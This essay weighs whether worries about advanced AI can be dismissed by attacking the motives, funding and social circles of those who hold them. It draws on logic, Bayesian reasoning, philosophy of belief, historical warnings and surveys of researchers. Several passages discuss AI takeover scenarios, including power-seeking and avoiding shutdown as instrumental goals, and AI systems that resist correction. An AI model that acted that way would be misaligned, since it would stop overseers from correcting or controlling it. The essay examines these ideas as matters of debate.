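The spoof is a good answer to anyone who thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but a weaker one to anyone who asks what the extra intelligence would let a machine do. Nick Bostrom compares humanity's position with AI to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison doesn't specify which abilities would give a machine similar power over people who may oppose it. A model that gets the top score on every benchmark may still have to wait weeks for bacteria to grow in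 a laboratory. Premise 1 is about work that confers power, so rising benchmark scores support it only to the extent that they predict success at that work.

Alexander also recalls that in 2022, when language models could not reliably add one trophy to two, he predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 managed the sum easily. If Pinker expected the failures to last because of his view of intelligence, their disappearance counts against that view, though a bad forecast does not by itself refute an argument. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated large language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

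In his letter, as IT之家 summarises it, Pinker also disputes premise 4. He says that stories like the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate and assume that a system would pursue one goal and ignore everything else. He had earlier mocked the idea that a tool might develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader who quotes that line in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* suggests that Pinker has not read about instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind premise 4. On that reasoning, a system with no wish to rule anyone might still seek money and computing power, or try to avoid being switched off.

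Instrumental convergence answers the point about lust, but not the point about single goals. A system trained to balance many aims, including obeying orders to stop, might have little reason to seize resources. Premise 3 concerns whether developers can reliably train such a system.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each man, covers some of their other differences. Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people provide as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Pinker dismisses numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. The satire may be unfair to both men, but these disagreements are about machines, forecasts and human oversight, and readers can take a side without knowing either man's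 social connections.

The personal quarrel was about what Pinker had done before he wrote his letter. Alexander accused him on X of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and "every other dirty attack he can think of". Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by calling most doomsday scenarios "preposterous", and said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

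Pinker is right about that distinction, and "preposterous" is a judgement on an idea, but he has not always kept to the distinction. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him faulting people who worry about AI for piling one dubious assumption on another, which is a proper criticism of an argument. In the same passage he remarks in brackets that these people share "membership" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities, which adds nothing to the criticism. If he did pass on the claim that people fear AI because they are male, he was repeating the argument of Bulver's mother almost word for word.

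Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wrote that it would be satisfying to watch him squirm on a stage. But he promised to answer the arguments before impugning Pinker's honour, which is the order Lewis recommended.

### Playing the nerd

*The Economist* accused the American right of the same fault. In a leader republished by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, it wrote that critics who want to accelerate AI "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball", meaning that they attack the people instead of their arguments. The leader called it "too crude" to describe effective altruists as a dangerous and cultish movement of fanatics.

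The leader then makes criticisms of its own. Some effective altruists think that insect life is worth more in total than human life, because there are so many insects. The leader argues that moral reasoning that reaches such an intolerable conclusion must contain a faulty step, even if the step is hidden. This objection is to the argument itself, so it would apply whoever had made the argument. It could undermine the priority claim, especially the version in which a tiny chance of extinction outweighs every present concern. It does not weaken the risk claim, because an intolerable outcome can still happen.

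The editorial, as printed in Hindustan Times, also makes Gebru's complaint that people alarmed about AI helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic and so probably sped up the race. If that is correct, it strengthens the risk argument, because premise 2 depends on competition.

Peter Singer responded to the memo that circulated in the White House and named him as an important forerunner of effective altruism. He complains that it brought up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without explaining why he holds them or showing that they had influenced the movement. The memo's author was using Singer to discredit effective altruism and, through it, a warning about AI.

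Singer is an odd choice for that purpose. He writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected to the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. Anyone who rejects views because Singer holds them would also have to reject his doubts about the fear of extinction. He thinks AI could cause extremely grave harm short of extinction, and that controlling it is no longer a distant concern. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% wanted to put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering and only 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

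Singer does not follow the rule about motives himself. Like Bulver, he points to his opponents' motives, which Lewis noticed anyone can do. He suggests that the administration may have singled out Anthropic because the company had refused in February to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without a human. This may well explain the attack, but it is not evidence that Anthropic is right about AI.

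### What the critics can answer

Many critics of AI risk do contest the premises, often in the same article where they speculate about the fear's origins. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the takeover scenario a science-fiction trope, then argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by helping design a vaccine against every dangerous virus. This is a real argument, but it does not refute premise 3. A system that could design such a vaccine might also be able to design a virus, and its benefits would not give its developers control over its goals.

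The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan relies more heavily on origins. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. On its own this is the genetic fallacy, applied to Hollywood instead of Moskovitz. But Mounk mentions that companies train AI on science fiction too, so a system might pick up ideas from stories about machines that take over the world. If that happened, the stories that inspired the fear would also contribute to the danger.

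A writer can also be suspicious of a claim's source and still offer a separate argument against the claim. *Consciousness Still Matters*, published in The Hinternet, admits that its writer cannot forget that Yudkowsky's warnings come from "the same community of nerds" that produced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. The essay then argues that much of Yudkowsky's case makes sense only if AI becomes conscious. That is open to doubt, since a chess program defends its king without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. But readers can assess this argument whatever they think of the writer's prejudice.

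A harder objection comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. People who want their arguments judged on the merits should give their critics an argument that stays the same while the critics examine it. Numbering the premises helps, but a critic who refutes one may still be told that the real danger lies elsewhere. The founders of Mechanize have an obvious interest in the dispute, but by the defenders' own rule that does not count against their complaint.

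Other critics object to influence or priorities, and facts about people and money are relevant to those objections. If the claim is that one foundation has too much power over AI policy, its grants are the evidence, and a reply about how neural networks learn would be irrelevant. Much of the anger at the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training was about influence or priorities. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about future risks. Someone who objects that the second group gets most of the attention may be disputing only the claim that future risks should take priority.

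Defenders also appeal to the speaker when it suits them. Jacob Coxon's resignation post relied on what the people building AI believe, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from because they assumed the technology's makers know best. When a warning depends on the authority of the people giving it, questions about those people are fair. Roytburg quotes Adelstein saying, just before his remark about wealthy people, that "even AI developers" see a few-percent chance of extinction. Anyone who says Moskovitz's belief is no argument against the danger can cite the developers' belief as an argument for it only if something about the developers makes their word worth more.

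Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, admits that he lacks the knowledge to judge AI technology. He looked for informed people who argue in good faith, and kept finding effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists, whom he groups together as "ERL". He describes the popular versions of their views as "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas" and says that the number of doomers who share them "gives me a lot of pause". But he adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", and he is still uncertain how dangerous AI is.

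## When the source of a belief is evidence

Like Josh Marshall, most people who have to form a view about advanced AI cannot judge for themselves how neural networks learn, so they have to decide whom to believe. For them, a speaker's income and friends are relevant to how far to trust the speaker's word.

### Arguments and testimony

A listener can examine the reasons given in an argument, but accepting testimony means taking the speaker's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a reference page on logic, gives the example of a liar. His testimony deserves little credit, but his dishonesty has no bearing on whether his argument is valid.

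*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes a similar distinction with probabilities. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur who hears two equally surprising claims about rocks. Arthur thinks the claim from a famous geologist is 90% likely to be true, and the claim from a 14-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes 10% likely. Neither speaker gives a reason, so Arthur has only their reputations to go on. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics, this time with explanations he can judge. One speaker gives a detailed explanation with references, and the other an argument with several leaps of faith.

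Yudkowsky's title borrows the term "screens off" from statistics. The facts about rocks affect which arguments are good, and good arguments affect what geologists believe, so a geologist's opinion is evidence about the arguments and, through them, the rocks. Once Arthur has examined the arguments himself, they screen off the geologist's authority, meaning that the geologist's opinion adds little. Similarly, someone who has studied a satellite picture learns little from hearing that a forecaster with the same picture expects rain.

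The screening is never complete, because the listener may misjudge the argument or be unaware of contrary evidence that an expert knows about. For example, someone may be convinced by the case for premise 3, that developers cannot reliably control which goals a system acquires, only because they have not heard the best objection.

A stated probability of catastrophe, such as Scott Alexander's, is mostly testimony. Readers can examine the five premises of the risk argument, but the combined figure depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thinks each premise is. That judgement is formed over years of reading and conversation, and the forecaster can explain only part of it in writing. A reader who adopts the figure is trusting that judgement, and may fairly ask whose books and conversations formed it. There is less reason for that trust if, as Olvera suspects, some alarmed people exaggerate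 their certainty to spur action. Their stated probabilities would then be weaker evidence, but the strength of the premises would not change.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an example of what a listener can miss by relying on someone's confidence. It argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident in a "fast take-off", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. The people predicting it had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower course, and when such arguments later appeared in print, a number of people became much more sympathetic to them. Someone who had heard only a confident prediction in 2005 could not have noticed this omission, but a careful reader of the arguments for a fast take-off might have.

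### What a biased warning is worth

Hahn, Harris and Corner write in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional accounts of argument barely address how reliable a source is. They recommend a Bayesian approach, in which one treats a speaker's statement as evidence and estimates how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious, and a group of experts then warns about it. Unbiased experts would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious. They sometimes raise false alarms, so they would also warn with probability 0.3 if it were not. Out of 100 such risks, 20 would be serious and 18 of those would draw a warning. The other 80 would be harmless, and 24 of them would draw a warning too. So 18 of the 42 warnings would be right, and the listener's belief should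 rise to 43%:

P(serious | warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The listener then learns that the experts' salaries come from a donor who is worried about this risk. She decides there is a 50% chance that the experts are biased and would have warned with probability 0.9 whatever the facts. The probability of a warning about a harmless risk is now halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6, and the same calculation gives a 27% chance that the danger is real. If she were certain of the bias, a warning would be equally likely either way and would not change her estimate.

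| The listener's view of the experts | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Even chance of bias | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Certainly biased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

Bias in favour of warning removes the support that the warning gave. The listener's belief falls from 43% to her prior, the 20% she held before anyone spoke, and no further, though the fall may feel like learning that the risk is small. If a critic proved that every warning about AI came from people on Moskovitz's payroll who would have said the same regardless, that too would only return her to 20%.

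The listener's starting estimate matters a great deal. If her 20% already reflected years of warnings from the same experts, she should remove the effect of those warnings as well, which would leave her estimate lower. A listener who starts at 1% should rise only to about 3% after a warning from experts she fully trusts. Someone who finds the whole scenario absurd will therefore learn little from testimony and would have to examine the premises.

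A suspect warning also does not weaken a credible one. Suppose the listener's belief is at 27% after hearing the experts who may be biased, and she then hears a warning from a separate group she has no reason to doubt. Her belief should rise to 53%, provided the second group is not just repeating the first.

Bias can count against a risk indirectly, when people who are keen to find evidence of the risk fail to find it. If Coefficient Giving's grantees spent years looking for AI systems that resist correction and never found one, the failed search would be evidence against the risk, and their eagerness would make that evidence stronger.

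### When an origin counts against a belief

The philosopher Kevin Klement reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). He argues that textbooks are too quick to call it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origin. If someone sees a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away, they are almost certainly right that it is there, and how they formed the belief is a good reason to accept it.

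It is much harder to show that a belief is false from the way someone formed it. Klement's example of an unreliable source is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one shows only that the belief is unsupported. A critic can conclude that the belief is probably false only if its source is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". If the experts in the example warned with probability 0.3 about serious risks and 0.9 about harmless ones, their warning should lower the listener's belief that the risk is serious from 20% to 8%.

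Klement thinks such sources are rare. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and astrologers who make very detailed predictions about someone's life. The donors, friends and ideology that effective altruists have in common may show that they are unreliable, but not that they are sources of this kind.

The astrologer is the closest comparison, because detailed forecasts usually get at least one detail wrong. The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, for example, is unlikely to come true exactly as written. But that would also be true if Pinker had written it, and this reason for doubt does not apply to the much less specific claim that advanced AI may disempower humanity.

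Klement's most useful point for this dispute concerns arguments that use the fact that someone believes a claim as evidence for it. He imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He reasons that he most likely got the belief from a newspaper or some other reliable source, so it is probably true. Because this argument relies on where the belief came from, a critic may offer a better explanation of the belief without committing the genetic fallacy.

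Jacob Coxon's resignation post relied on an argument of this kind: if the people who build AI fear it, they have probably seen something frightening from the inside. A critic can answer that many of them were afraid before they were hired, because AI laboratories recruited from a community in which the fear was already common. That is a fair reply to Coxon, but it does not address premise 3. The critic also has to show that recruitment explains the fear better than inside knowledge does, and both may have contributed. A similar reply applies to people who say that AI risk must be nonsense because most professors ignored it for years, since professors may have avoided the subject to protect their reputations.

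Insults can pass for this sort of reply. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of psychological research, describes the hypothesis that personal abuse seems less unreasonable when a speaker presents it as a challenge to an opponent's authority. It helps to check whether the opponent claimed any authority. If Yudkowsky offers an argument about how training works, asking why anyone should trust a man who writes Harry Potter fan fiction is just abuse.

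Klement also shows how an extra fact can undermine a reasonable inference. A man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Similarly, ten years of work on AI is a reason to trust someone's opinion of it, but less of a reason if their career depends on the danger being real. Klement applies the point to himself as well. A mathematician who is usually right about his own proofs should be less sure of one he accepted under pressure to publish. An AI safety researcher can likewise ask whether such pressure has affected her own conclusions.

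### Learning why you believe something

White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example. He believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. A debunking argument applies when the cause has no such connection with the truth. In one well-known version, evolution gave people certain moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive, whether or not they were true.

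A debunking argument against the fear of AI would run like this:

- (B1) People in AI safety believe that AI may escape human control because of a longing for salvation, a donor's money or their friends' approval.
- (B2) These causes would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
- (B3) Therefore the belief is unjustified.

B3 is easier to defend than the claim that the danger is unreal, because it claims less. Most of the evidence critics have collected about grants, group houses and friendships supports B1. B2 is the assumption from the Bayesian example that bias is certain. No list of grants can establish it, because people with generous donors may still change their minds when the evidence changes. People can also find new reasons for a belief they already hold. For example, a student may come to fear AI because her friends do, and later find better grounds.

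In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova asks when discovering the cause of a belief should change the believer's mind. She starts with G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", holds because of what its words mean, while a synthetic truth depends on how the world is.) It disturbed Cohen that a whim seemed to have settled his opinion.

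The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people in Cohen's position had nothing to worry about. If their reasons are good, they can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to those reasons. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who discovers that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt that belief, however sure they feel.

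She also describes an imaginary experiment in which you watch a short video, read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, find the evidence for it overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email to say that half the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, and that they cannot tell you which version you saw. You cannot reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to miss the cues, because that reasoning relies on the judgement you now have reason to doubt.

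Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means setting aside the belief and the arguments for it when assessing their own reliability. She gives no formula for how much to revise, since that depends on how likely it is that a bad influence affected the belief and how strong its effect is.

The imaginary student described by Ahmed and her colleagues met the case for AI risk in a campus group. Suppose an equally able friend joined a different group, which studied bias in algorithms, and now finds talk of extinction silly. The student cannot defend her confidence by saying that her group was better because it was right about extinction. She could defend it if her group had read the other side's best papers and her friend's had not. If neither can find such a difference, both should become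 less confident.

White suspects that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement. He thinks Cohen should be troubled because equally intelligent people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason for doubt. Her reply shows how a critic can add to the disagreement itself by pointing to the AI safety community's money or reading habits. Pinker and Alexander each already have a reason to think again because they disagree. The money gives Alexander a further reason only if it could plausibly have led him astray.

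Every belief owes something to irrelevant influences, so too strict a standard for keeping beliefs would leave people with none. One such standard requires people to give up any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable about matters of that kind. White rejects it because sceptics have traditionally used it to argue that nobody knows anything. No one can prove that they are not a brain in a vat without trusting their own senses and reasoning. White concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning "from within".

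Vavova thinks this concedes too much, and that people should revise their beliefs only when they have positive evidence that they are wrong. In her example, a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, which gives you no such evidence. Another friend does give you evidence when she confesses that yesterday she tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat.

"You only think that because you live in Berkeley" is like the first friend's remark, unless the critic can say how living in Berkeley leads people to overestimate the danger. Critics who cite the selection effects described earlier are trying to do this. But some critics ask for more than Vavova would. They want AI safety researchers to prove first, without relying on any of their views about AI, that they are good judges of superintelligence. No one can prove this, because no one has a record of judging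 superintelligence. The same standard would also rule out Pinker's claim that the doomsday scenarios are preposterous.

Many real cases fall between a coin toss and idle speculation. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls them "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but does not justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the worry is a reason to do something about it. For a researcher in Berkeley, that might mean spending time with able people who heard the argument and were not persuaded. Most of what critics have learned about the AI safety community probably belongs in this category, and gives a member reason to check her views with outsiders but not to abandon them.

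### The same test for sceptics

Philosophers have long distinguished how a belief arises from what justifies it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, dates wide agreement on this to at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published *Experience and Prediction*. Historians of science often went further, explaining true theories by the evidence and false ones by religion, politics or vanity.

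The sociologist David Bloor objected to this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His symmetry principle is that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. If ambition helped to spread a mistaken theory, a historian should also ask whether it helped to spread the correct one. Bloor counted experience among the causes of belief, so he did not deny that evidence has influence. Nor did he mean that all theories are equally good. He also expected sociologists to apply the principle to their own work.

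The principle is a safeguard against Bulverism. If Yudkowsky's fear needs to be explained by money, friends and temperament, so does Sacks's lack of fear, and his AI investments are an obvious explanation. Pinker is well known for arguing that human life has been getting better, and an AI catastrophe would undermine that argument. Professors who dismissed AI safety as fringe would have to admit an embarrassing mistake if it turned out to matter. Other people may prefer not to think about dying. Gebru and Torres have built their careers and friendships partly on opposing the people they write about.

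These explanations do not show that AI is dangerous, just as Moskovitz's grants do not show that it is safe. Suppose the experts in the earlier example reassure the public whenever they do not warn. If they are unbiased, they reassure with probability 0.1 when the risk is serious and 0.7 when it is not. Their reassurance should then lower a listener's belief that the risk is serious from 20% to about 3%. If there is an even chance that they would reassure people with probability 0.7 whether or not the risk is serious, the belief should fall only to 12.5%. If they certainly would, it should stay at 20%. Learning about Sacks's investments can therefore undo the reassurance people took from his words, but it should not make them more worried than they were before he spoke.

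A listener who examines only one side's motives can go badly wrong. Suppose she starts at 20% and hears a warning from one group and a reassurance from another. If she trusts both, she should end up at about 10%. If she decides that the group that gave the warning is certainly biased and never questions the other group's motives, she will end up at 3%. If she does the reverse, she will end up at 43%. If she decides that both groups are certainly biased, she is back at 20% and has to look at the premises.

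Applying the same test to both sides may show that one is more biased than the other. Someone whose fortune depends on AI stocks deserves more suspicion than someone who could earn as much in another job, whichever side they are on.

### How people react to attacks on a speaker

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, tested whether people weigh a suspect source sensibly, using the extreme case of someone who rejects an idea because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, the strength of this argument depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour a bad idea than a good one. Suppose a listener thinks a policy is as likely to be bad as good, and believes that Hitler would have backed 60% of bad policies and 30% of good ones. Learning that he backed this one should raise her estimate that it is bad from 50% to 67%.

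In three experiments, participants' judgements of the argument varied with the factors that matter on the Bayesian view. Harris and colleagues also used each participant's stated probabilities to calculate how convincing that person should find the argument. The calculation had no adjustable parameters, so they could not tune it to fit the answers, and they report that the results supported the Bayesian account.

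This suggests that people who hear an attack on a speaker do not simply react to a hated name. But their conclusions are only as good as the probabilities they start with. Someone who wrongly believes that nine out of ten AI safety researchers would say anything for a grant may reason well from that belief and still discount their warnings far too much. The memo that circulated in the White House mentioned Bankman-Fried, who also worried about AI. His support would count against the risk claim only if he had been wrong about such dangers more often than right. His fraud is strong evidence about his honesty with other people's money, but poor evidence about how often he was wrong about these dangers.

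Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how much damage different attacks do. They ran the same experiment twice, first with 439 American college students, then with 199 adults from across the United States. Each person read 12 scientific claims, mixed with 12 others that disguised the study's purpose. The 12 test claims were invented or unfamiliar, so that nobody would already have firm opinions about them. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

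Six of the claims appeared alone, and the other six each came with a different kind of one-sentence criticism. For Dr Martinez, the criticism in one version was that his study had no control group, and in another that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with instructions to judge the claim and not the researcher. The table gives the average loss of support, in points, compared with the same claim without criticism.

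| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw in its method | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

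Barnes and colleagues found that a conflict of interest did about as much harm as a flaw in the method, though they had expected criticism of the research itself to do the most. The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant. A politician who wants people to doubt a warning about AI may therefore do as well by naming the donor as by finding a mistake in the research, which is usually harder.

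This does not mean the participants were unreasonable. They knew nothing about the foot powder except what Dr Martinez said, so they had to rely on testimony, and a paid consultant's testimony is weaker evidence. Accusing a scientist of faking the study also did no more damage than pointing out a flaw in it. This is roughly what we would expect from the Bayesian example, because once a statement has lost all its support, a further attack cannot reduce that support.

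But participants always saw the claim with a scientist's name attached, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have thought of it without one. It therefore cannot show whether the charge of a conflict of interest only cancelled the support that Dr Martinez's word had given the claim, or whether people also mistook the charge for evidence that the powder does not prevent cancer.

The reactions in the last two rows are harder to defend. A careless researcher deserves less trust than a careful one, but news of carelessness had no statistically significant effect on either group. If people treat AI forecasters the same way, they will pay close attention to who funds a forecaster and too little to how good the forecaster is.

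## Do people outside the movement reach the same conclusion?

If people fear advanced AI because they belong to effective altruism or its social circle, we would expect most people with no ties to either not to fear it. Some writers feared it decades before the movement began, and pollsters have since surveyed thousands of AI researchers and members of the public about it.

### Warnings older than the movement

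In 1951 Alan Turing gave a lecture in Manchester on whether machines could think. He expected that once they began to, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect "the machines to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where people have destroyed their machines for fear of this. Turing did not say when this would happen or why machines would want control.

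Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a reason to worry about machines in *Science* in 1960 that does not depend on what they want. He argued that a machine can act faster than people can follow, so they may notice a mistake too late to stop it. They should therefore be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want. He compared the risk to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a couple's wish for £200 by killing their son, whose employer then pays them that sum. Wiener's argument covers much of premises 3 and 5. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and does only what people put into it.

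I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described a feedback loop in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His article nonetheless begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

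These warnings show that people can arrive at something close to premises 1, 3 and 5 by thinking about machines, without the donors or culture that critics hold responsible. But the three men were not fully independent of one another, since Good and Turing were colleagues. Good's article also later influenced Yudkowsky and Bostrom. People remember these warnings because the worry later spread, and nobody has counted the scientists of that era who considered the idea and were not worried. None of the three said how likely a disaster was, which is what most of today's disagreement is about.

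### Two scientists who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton began warning publicly about human extinction from AI in 2023, but LeCun did not.

Bengio had known the arguments for years. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalls reading several books and talking to people about AI safety without taking it seriously. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of his essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* vaguely remembers raising the subject with him long before, and that Bengio jokingly asked if the commenter was a journalist, then said AI was still very far from such concerns.

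Bengio says he changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, when he began to think that his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He describes his motive as love, not fear. That may explain why he returned to arguments he had put aside, but it isn't evidence about AI. His surprise at ChatGPT is evidence, because it bears on premise 1. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that he and most other AI researchers had not expected such abilities for decades.

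In the 2024 essay, he responds to people who told him not to worry. Some said that AI only predicts the next word, and he replies that the danger depends on what a system can do, not how it does it. Others trusted companies to build safe systems out of self-interest, and he cites fossil fuels and thalidomide as counterexamples. His main complaint is that none of these people can show him a method for controlling a system more capable than its makers. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, which is fair if the basic case for AI risk is already plausible, but many sceptics would dispute that it is.

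Much of the essay's reasoning is familiar from the AI safety community, including the point that a system may seek power as a means to a harmless goal. But Bengio thinks the simplest way for an AI to acquire a dangerous goal is for a person to give it one, perhaps someone who values intelligence more than humanity. That route does not depend on premise 3. This difference suggests that he worked through the argument himself and did not simply adopt it from others.

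Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and no longer thought so. His view changed because he came to suspect that computers might learn better than brains do. If 1,000 copies of a digital system each train on different material, they can share what they learn exactly and almost at once, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly in words.

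Hinton had also met the arguments earlier. The *New Yorker* reported that in 2015 he told Nick Bostrom he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. In 2017 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which lists Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others to show that its cause looked respectable.

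Both men had encountered the movement's ideas, but neither raised the alarm until AI itself surprised him. Gebru's theory that a conversation with Max Tegmark converted Bengio may explain the final step, but not why years of earlier reading and conversation had so little effect.

Money is an even weaker explanation for Bengio's change of mind. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, but he did not start campaigning about extinction until 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit whose early backers included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. He already held his belief by then, so this money cannot have caused it, but it does give him more to lose if he changes his mind again. His change of mind in 2023 is therefore better evidence than what he says about the risk now.

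Hinton's and Bengio's warnings also influence what other people think. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A young researcher who became worried after seeing their names there adds little to the evidence Hinton and Bengio had already provided.

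### What AI researchers answer

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts is part of the AI safety community and has received money from Open Philanthropy, but it invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, and most respondents do not work on safety.

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers replied, a response rate of about 15%. One question asked how likely it was that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of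 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The wording made little difference. The median was 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and that about 10% replied. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The median answer had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

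The table combines Portfolio's figures with those in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The last column gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The first two surveys asked about long-run effects that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so the figures in the third column are not strictly comparable across rows.

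| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of a catastrophe | Machines better at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
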